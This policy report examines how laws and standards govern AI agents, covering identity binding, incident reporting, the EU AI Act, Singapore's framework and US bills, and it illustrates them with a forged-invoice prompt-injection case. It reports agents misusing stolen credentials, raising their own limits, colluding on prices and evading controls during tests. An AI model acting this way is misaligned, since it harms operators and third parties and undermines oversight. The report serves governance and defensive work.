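Identity binding reduces anonymity, which some people need. A whistleblower might use an agent to send documents to a journalist, and could lose their job if the agent were publicly linked to their name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action. This would keep the name from the public, but a data breach at the intermediary or an overly broad court order could still expose it. IDs can also help attackers, who could use them to work out which websites a wealthy person's agent visits and plant prompt injections there.

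Small vendors may struggle to get recognised. Signing algorithms are free to use, but a shop that accepts only well-known keys shuts out a new vendor whose signatures are just as valid. Certificates add a fixed cost. If one costs $50,000 a year, a vendor with 10,000 customers pays $5 per customer, while a vendor with 50 customers pays $1,000. An open directory of keys would reduce this disadvantage, as would pricing certificates by risk, but someone would have to keep fraudsters out of the directory.

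The most serious difficulty is that criminals can simply leave their agents unidentified. A missing signature is a useful warning only if most honest agents sign. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop, of which ten are hostile and never sign:

| Share of the 990 honest agents that sign | Honest agents without a signature | Hostile share of unsigned agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in 30 | 957 | About 1% |
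| Nine in ten | 99 | About 9% |

In the first case, the shop would turn away 957 honest agents to stop ten hostile ones. In the second, it would turn away 99. It might then reasonably ask unsigned agents for extra proof before they buy anything expensive. Early adopters therefore get little for their effort, which may explain why so few products sign. The shop also has to recognise that the visitor is an agent. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the head of an industry group on identity risk considers agents posing as human users one of the biggest dangers.

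An agent can also use valid credentials that were not issued to it, as OpenAI's agents did when they found working Hugging Face credentials. Identification helps trace ordinary mistakes by honest companies' agents. It does much less against people who steal credentials, so companies also need a way to warn one another.

### Control incidents and near misses

The October 2026 practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA include definitions that could make such warnings comparable. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. It can happen during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

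The table applies these definitions to some invented events, along with the payment example.

| What the invoice agent does | Likely classification |
| --- | --- |
| It finds an administrator's password and raises its own payment limit | Control incident |
| It tries the password, but the payment software refuses it | Near miss, because an up-to-date password would have worked |
| It obeys the forged e-mail and sends $80,000 to a fraudster | Neither, because the instruction came from an attacker |
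| It misreads $800 as $8,000 and overpays a supplier | Probably neither, because it was doing its assigned job and defeated no limit |

NIST also distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The forged e-mail might count as a cybersecurity incident because it led to a false entry in the supplier records. The misread invoice would probably fit neither definition, although a company might lose more money to misread invoices than to rogue agents. NIST is considering separate guidance on malfunctions and misuse, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

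The ten practices fall into five stages, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes in detail:

1. **Prepare:** Organisations limit each agent's access to what its task requires, rehearse their response and assume that agents will find security flaws.
2. **Detect:** They monitor the agents and try to defeat their own monitors. They also plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent reaches a place it should not.
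3. **Respond:** They stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including actions that the system refused.
4. **Recover:** They rebuild from a clean version and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. **Report:** They inform affected parties and the government, and share details with the public where appropriate.

The voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, and CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A manufacturer could easily adopt the fourth stage by replaying the forged e-mail after changing the agent's permissions.

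National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts agree, a company that ignored them could find it harder to defend against a negligence claim, even though no law required it to follow them.

### Legal deadlines and their gaps

Two state laws set deadlines for reporting the most serious AI incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A separate federal rule will require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, but CISA has not finished the rule.

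| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of such models, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
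| Federal cyber rule (pending) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Significant cyber incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| October 2026 practices | Nobody; reports are voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None |

New York's shorter deadline could matter a great deal when a fault affects many companies. Suppose fraudsters exploit a faulty update to divert $80,000 a day from each of ten companies. By the deadline, losses would reach $2.4 million under a three-day rule and $12 million under a 15-day rule.

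But neither state's law would cover those thefts. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
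- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last part excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. It is the only part that might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skills was designed to provoke an escape.

The state laws also leave out most companies that run agents. The manufacturer and most vendors aren't covered because they don't train models. A developer below New York's revenue threshold doesn't have to meet the 72-hour deadline, and neither state requires reports of near misses. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. That would extend the duty to some more companies, but not to ordinary deployers.

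### The case for a shared database

Supporters of wider reporting argue that pooled reports would reveal faults that no company could detect alone. In a hypothetical example, 500 companies use the same invoice agent, and an update raises each one's chance of a misdirected payment from 0.2% to 2% a month. A single company would expect only one such payment in about four years, so it could not notice the change. Across all 500, the expected number rises from one a month to ten, which an analyst would probably notice within weeks.

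Chan and colleagues list cybersecurity reporting among the models for an AI incident-reporting system. SC Media's *One report, many missions* explains that when one company notices strange logins, another finds malicious software and a third suffers an outage, only the combined reports reveal a single campaign. Reid and colleagues extend the idea to faults that arise between agents. For example, pricing agents from competing shops might each learn that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Customers would then pay too much, although no shop had told its agent to collude. A shop that monitors its agent's written reasoning might notice. If none did, the marketplace could still detect the matching price rises by comparing all the shops' prices.

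All this depends on companies sending in reports. If only one in ten reported in the invoice example, then after the update the database would receive about one report a month, which analysts could easily dismiss as bad luck. A jump in reports could also mean that more companies had started reporting, so analysts would need to know how many companies take part and how much they use their agents.

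Companies have good reasons not to report problems. Suppose reporting a near miss carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million. Reporting then costs the company $20,000 on average. If the warning would save other companies five payments of $80,000, it is worth $400,000 to them, but the company that reports gains nothing. Reid and colleagues say that data on real failures are scarce and that public databases mostly contain dramatic cases that were already known. The subtler failures that companies find internally rarely appear there, although they may be the most useful to others.

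Legal advice can reinforce this silence. National Law Review notes that the October practices don't mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps many communications between lawyers and clients out of court. It recommends that companies have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. That is sensible for the company, but the lawyer may advise against sharing the findings to preserve privilege.

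Several protections could make reporting less risky:

- Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation, which lets an industry learn from mistakes without damaging the reputation of whoever admits them. They add that holding companies accountable will probably take government action as well.
- SC Media argues, for cyber incidents, that a company should face no extra liability because of how the government later shares its report.
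- SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law.

Someone harmed by an agent may object that confidentiality hides the evidence they need. This objection is strong if a law protects everything a company mentions in a report, but much weaker if the law protects only the report itself, because a court could still order the company to hand over its action log and bank records.

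Reports would also need a common format. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If one company labels an incident "wrong payment" and another labels a similar one "agent error", an analyst may miss that both companies used the same faulty update.

### Affected people outside the system

The October practices include notifying parties whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, is therefore partly unfair to complain that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Organisations should also share timelines and transcripts with the notified parties, and set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents.

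But these steps are voluntary, and notification centres on damaged computer systems. The subcontractor in the payment example lost income while its own systems kept working, so nobody would notify it. The NIST workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on notification. These would help the manufacturer learn of a fault from its vendor, but they would not help the subcontractor, which has no contract with either company. The subcontractor could use a channel for outside reports only if it knew that an agent had caused the delay.

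California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but an unpaid invoice is far too minor to count as one. Chan and colleagues would also let agents report one another, since an agent that deals with many others may notice faults that no person sees. The supplier's billing agent, for example, could report that a payment marked as sent had never arrived. Such a system would need to filter out false reports, because attackers could use agents to write thousands of convincing ones and distract regulators from real incidents.

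## How laws and public standards divide oversight duties

Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Before that, someone has to test the agent, limit its access and monitor it, and no single company is well placed to do all three. In the payment example, the developer knew the model, the vendor knew the product's safeguards and the manufacturer knew what the agent could access, so each could easily have assumed that another had dealt with the danger.

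Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or is accountable for all of it. Governments can respond by giving each party its own duties and making the parties share information, as the EU does, or by making one party accountable for the whole arrangement, as Singapore does. The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary standards, but bills in Congress would add registration for some agents and emergency powers over the largest models.

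| Approach | Who must act | When | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developer and vendor, and to a lesser extent the deployer | Mostly before release | Usually the vendor itself; authorities can investigate |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Deployer | Before and during use | The deployer |
| US federal standards (voluntary) | Any organisation that chooses to follow them | No deadline | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it |
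| US registration and emergency powers (proposed) | Vendors of consumer agents; the largest developers | Before an agent enters a platform; during an emergency | Federal Trade Commission; Homeland Security Department |

### How the EU classifies an agent

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties start later. It applies to companies anywhere in the world if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use the AI's output. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose model and the vendor is the "provider" of an AI system.

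Classifying an agent takes three steps:

1. Decide whether it is an AI system, which means roughly a machine that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce decisions or other outputs. Most agents qualify.
2. Decide whether it is high-risk. It is if it serves as a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. These include employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and justice.
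3. Look at the model underneath. If it is among the most capable general-purpose models, its developer has extra duties.

The second step matters most for vendors and deployers. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers is not, no matter how much money it can move, because paying invoices isn't in any of the eight areas.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can have both high-risk and other uses. Draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May 2026, treat such a product as high-risk unless the vendor consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the other documents show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Two manufacturers that use agents only for invoices could therefore face different rules. The high-risk rules would cover a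 general office agent whose instructions explain how to screen job applicants, but not an agent built only for invoices.

A deployer can also change an agent's classification. If the manufacturer began using its invoice agent to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the vendor's duties. Under a 2026 amendment, the original vendor would have to hand over technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the product for high-risk use.

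Some cases remain unclear, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational education. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, over a year before the EU adopted the final text, so the share may now be lower.

### What each party owes under the Act

The vendor of a high-risk agent must manage risks throughout the product's life and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also build the agent so that people can monitor, override and stop it.

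The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs and suspend the agent if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price certain insurance, must also assess the effects on people's rights before first use.

These duties will apply to AI in the eight listed areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that explain them were late.

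The developer's extra duties concern "systemic risks", which arise from the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The developer must evaluate its model, reduce those risks and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model's tendency to treat forged invoices as genuine would probably not count as any of these.

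No authority has to approve an agent before it goes on sale. Vendors usually assess their own products, and outside assessment is compulsory only in limited cases. National authorities enforce the high-risk rules, but the EU's AI Office takes over when one company made both the model and the product. The AI Office would therefore oversee OpenAI's own agents, while a national authority would oversee another vendor's agent built on an OpenAI model. Both kinds of authority can, among other things, demand documents and order a product off the market. People can complain to a national authority, but the AI Act gives them no right to sue.

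### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates the wrong thing. It attaches duties to a model or product, while an agent's risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions it receives later. They identify several consequences:

- The vendor must design for human oversight, but the deployer does not clearly have to put that design into practice.
- Companies that make the tools agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories, so only contracts govern what they must disclose.
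- Authorities get most of their information before release or in periodic reports, when they may learn little about how an agent behaves in use.
- The Act requires a stop button that brings a system to a safe state, but an agent that has taken an irreversible action may have no safe state to return to.

How much oversight a deployer must provide depends on how strictly courts read the duty to follow the vendor's instructions. A deployer would arguably break the law if it ignored an instruction to hold every payment to a recently changed account, but it could comply by doing very little if the instructions only recommended "appropriate human oversight".

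Gardhouse and colleagues also object to the Act's accuracy requirement, because many agents do work that has no single correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. This objection is much weaker for an invoice agent, because there is a correct answer to whether an account number belongs to the supplier.

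There is a good case for the Act's approach, some of it from its critics' own analysis. Classifying agents by use puts the heaviest duties on those that decide who gets a job or a loan, rather than those that sort holiday photographs. The high-risk rules also require vendors to keep managing risks after release. The code of practice requires developers to test models in combination with tools and to leave a safety margin for what the tests miss. Gardhouse and colleagues consider its requirements on performance comparatively comprehensive. The draft guidelines and the amendment on changed uses also show that the EU can adapt the rules without starting again.

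This defence is convincing for a hiring agent, but it does not help the manufacturer, whose agent can send any sum to a fraudster without entering a high-risk area. Contract law and financial regulation may suit business losses better, and Gardhouse and colleagues recommend turning to those fields. But relying on them would mean that the Act solves the many-hands problem only for the uses on its list.

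### Singapore's framework for deployers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework written specifically for AI agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

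IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks deployers to do four things:

- **Limit risks in advance.** They should choose suitable tasks and give each agent only the tools and data it needs. An employee should not be able to give an agent more authority than the employee has.
- **Keep people accountable.** They should divide responsibilities among managers, product teams, security staff and users. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should audit whether those approvals work.
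- **Use technical controls.** They should test whole tasks as well as single answers, release agents gradually and monitor them.
- **Prepare users.** They should explain what an agent can do and see, and train employees without letting their basic skills fade.

IMDA separates the factors that make a mistake more harmful from those that make it more likely. The invoice agent's mistakes could be more harmful because it moves money, can edit records and makes payments that are hard to reverse. They are also more likely because it reads e-mails from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection.

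IMDA suggests "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data can move through a system, which is closely related to the fault behind the $80,000 loss. A map of the invoice agent's data would have shown that a new account number could pass from an outside e-mail into the supplier's record and then to the payment, letting a stranger decide where the money went. Nobody would have needed to inspect the model or guess what a forged e-mail might say.

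Under the framework, the deployer should address the many-hands problem by settling security, performance and data protection in its contracts. If a vendor's product lacks controls such as a log of tool calls, the deployer should look for an alternative or narrow the agent's job. This is realistic because even a small customer that cannot negotiate with a vendor can refuse to connect the agent to its payment system.

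But the customer has to recognise the danger first. At a company with a dozen employees, the manager, the product team and the security staff may be the same person. Nobody outside the company checks whether that person has read the framework, and much of its guidance is only that organisations "consider" a measure.

### Federal standards in the United States

In February 2026, NIST's AI centre, CAISI (now called CAISSI), launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence and that agents act securely and work smoothly with one another. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity.

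NIST began by asking questions. In January NIST (2026) had requested comments on agent security to inform voluntary guidelines. Its concept paper on identity then asked, for example, whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains. Several publications on related subjects followed:

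- **March:** NIST (2026) reported on the monitoring of AI after release, drawing on three workshops and a literature review. The report lists gaps and open questions, including repeated calls for more guidance.
- **August:** In a post about weak login and permission practices, NIST pointed out that many of these problems have troubled identity management for decades.
- **October:** NIST published its ten identity tenets, and it issued the incident practices jointly with two security agencies.

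Biometric Update reports that NIST also plans a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology. Most of the work so far consists of questions, principles and lists of gaps. An auditor who thought the invoice agent had too much access could cite the tenets, but they contain no test that the agent could clearly fail.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST one year after enactment to write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover testing, continuous checks on agents' actions, tamper-proof logs and a machine-readable inventory of every agent an organisation runs. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

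The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The manufacturer might have to list its invoice agent and protect the log if it sold valves to the Navy, but could ignore the standards if it sold only to breweries. Public purchasing can still spread a standard widely, because a vendor that builds a better log for federal contractors may well give it to every customer.

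The bill's supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could gain customers from such standards. Axios noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress in Congress.

### Registration and emergency powers

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) concerns agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill was still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

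The bill is partly about competition. A platform would have to let a user's chosen agent do what the user could do, on terms that do not favour the platform's own agents. In return, the agent's vendor would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accept duties that no contract could waive. It would have to:

- follow the user's instructions and avoid self-dealing
- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising
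- take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would
- keep auditable records in real time

*AI AGENT Act*, a bill summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, compares these duties to those of a fiduciary, who must put another person's interests first. An AI travel agent bound by them could not choose a hotel because the hotel paid the agent's vendor a commission. The FTC could remove a vendor from the register, in which case the vendor would lose access to the platforms, and could seek penalties for each affected user.

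Certification by a recognised body would create a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance. Officials would treat a certified agent as compliant until someone produced evidence that it was not, such as a log showing that it favoured hotels that paid commission. This would give vendors a reason to seek certification, but it would make a careless certifier more dangerous. The presumption should end when the agent changes substantially.

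The bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate interface. It does not address agents that operate a user's browser as if they were the user, such as Perplexity's Comet, the subject of the dispute with Amazon. It also does not specify who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected.

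The AI Kill Switch Act addresses much larger dangers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to suspend users, stop a model's operations and shut it down completely.

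If a system threatened catastrophic harm, the Homeland Security Department could first order the model slowed or access to it limited, then order a shutdown if the threat were severe. Ignoring a shutdown order could bring a penalty of $20 million a day. That would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day. But the penalty would be only about 15% of daily revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, which might pay it while fighting the order in court if it was convinced the order was mistaken.

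An emergency power also works only if someone notices the emergency. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, so a shutdown order would almost certainly have come too late to prevent it, though it could still have limited later damage. The order would have had to stop many agents by then, since METR found that some 700 had carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

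Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act addresses the cause of that incident more directly. It would require secure testing of advanced models before release and set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. The security requirement matters because tests themselves have done harm. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party.

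### Applying the rules to the $80,000 payment

The table assumes that every rule and bill was already in effect when the manufacturer bought its agent.

| Rule | What someone would have had to do beforehand | Whether it would have stopped the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, narrow invoice agent | The developer tests the model for systemic risks; the vendor and manufacturer have no high-risk duties | Very unlikely |
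| AI Act, general office agent that counts as high-risk | The vendor manages foreseeable risks and designs for oversight; the manufacturer follows the instructions and monitors | Possibly, if the instructions covered changes of bank details |
| Singapore's framework | The manufacturer limits access, traces untrusted data and requires approval of payments (all voluntary) | Probably, if it acted on what the tracing showed |
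| Stop Rogue AI Act | The manufacturer lists the agent, tests it and protects its log (voluntary for most companies) | It depends on the standards NIST wrote |
| AI AGENT Act | Probably nothing, because the agent does not act for a consumer on a large platform | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer makes sure it can shut the model down | No |

Approval alone might not have been enough under Singapore's framework, because the invoice matched its purchase order. The framework's advice on access and data is more useful.

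The most relevant instructions are therefore in a voluntary document, while the rules with large penalties mostly do not apply to the manufacturer. This is partly deliberate, since legislators wrote the binding rules to protect people's rights and consumers and to prevent catastrophes. People disagree about whether those rules should also bind an ordinary company that uses a payment agent.

### The case for binding rules

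Supporters of binding rules need to establish four points:

1. Some harm is too serious to leave to compensation afterwards.
2. Companies that need controls most will not adopt them voluntarily.
3. Legislators can write rules that fit agents.
4. Regulators can find out whether companies obey.

The harms differ greatly in seriousness. The point is very strong for the dangers behind the Kill Switch Act, because no payment can make up for a disaster that kills 50 people. It is weak for the manufacturer, which can absorb an $80,000 loss or insure against it. The subcontractor's case falls in between, because the business might not survive the wait for its money.

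EY's survey of large US companies, which found that governance was being bypassed, suggests that voluntary controls can fail under pressure. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, and 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Meta has refused. Signatories who follow the code are presumed to comply with a binding law, so their signing is weak evidence of what they would do without that law.

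It is hard to write suitable rules for an agent's behaviour. The EU's standards for high-risk systems were not due until the end of 2026, and they provide methods for measuring accuracy but set no minimum. California and New York regulate developers above a certain size, which avoids the problem of classifying products, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this misses capable agents from smaller companies.

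Rules about permissions, such as the accountants' rule on dividing duties, are easier to write and last longer.

The point about regulators is the most doubtful. In late 2025 the EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in six units, only two of which deal with rules for agents. METR, which has a narrower focus on risks from agents, employed 30 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

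Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that its senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. The AI Office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power that serious tests require, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

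The number of experts a regulator needs depends on what the rule requires it to check. Suppose an authority has 20 inspectors who each work 220 days a year, and it oversees 5,000 companies that let agents make payments. If testing one agent's behaviour takes 20 days, the inspectors can examine 220 companies a year and would reach each one about every 23 years. If reading an agent's list of permissions takes one day, they can examine 4,400 companies a year. Staff shortages are therefore a much stronger objection to rules that require regulators to judge how a model behaves than to simple limits on access.

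### The case for voluntary standards and liability

The alternative is to have experts write voluntary standards and to make companies pay for harm caused by their carelessness. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, favours industry-led standards, and US officials urged other G20 countries in September to take a hands-off approach to AI.

Voluntary guidance is appealing partly because it can be published quickly. Singapore published detailed advice on agents while the EU was still preparing standards for its high-risk rules, and IMDA expects to keep revising the framework. But voluntary work can also be slow. NIST published its identity tenets eight months after its concept paper and has not yet published the practical guide.

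Standards matter only if companies have a reason to follow them, and liability gives companies more reason to prevent some losses than others. The manufacturer wants to protect its own money, but it has much less reason to consider the subcontractor's losses, because the subcontractor would probably recover nothing in court.

A standard must also be specific for courts to use it to measure reasonable care. A judge would struggle to decide, for example, whether the manufacturer had "considered" suitable checkpoints.

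The argument also assumes that deployers can get the information they need from vendors and developers. The many-hands problem applies here too, because a customer paying $12,000 a year can rarely insist on seeing how often an agent accepted forged bank details in testing. A law could require vendors to disclose that rate and still let each customer decide how to use the agent. Customers could then compare products, and courts could ask what a careful company would have done with the information. This disclosure duty would make liability work better, even though it would be binding.

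Many of the conflicts between states and countries that opponents of binding rules warn about are overlaps. For example, a developer that must report an incident to both New York and California can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Duplication still costs money. If ten states each required their own $20,000 audit of the same agent, a vendor would pay $200,000 for much the same information. States could spare vendors most of that cost by accepting one another's audits.

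A direct contradiction between state laws would be more serious. If one state required companies to keep for two years every e-mail an agent had read, and another required them to delete personal messages after 30 days, a company covered by both laws could not obey both when an agent read a personal e-mail. A single federal law could prevent such contradictions. But if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with only voluntary standards, the largest developers would no longer have to report serious incidents to California or New York, or undergo annual audits in Illinois.
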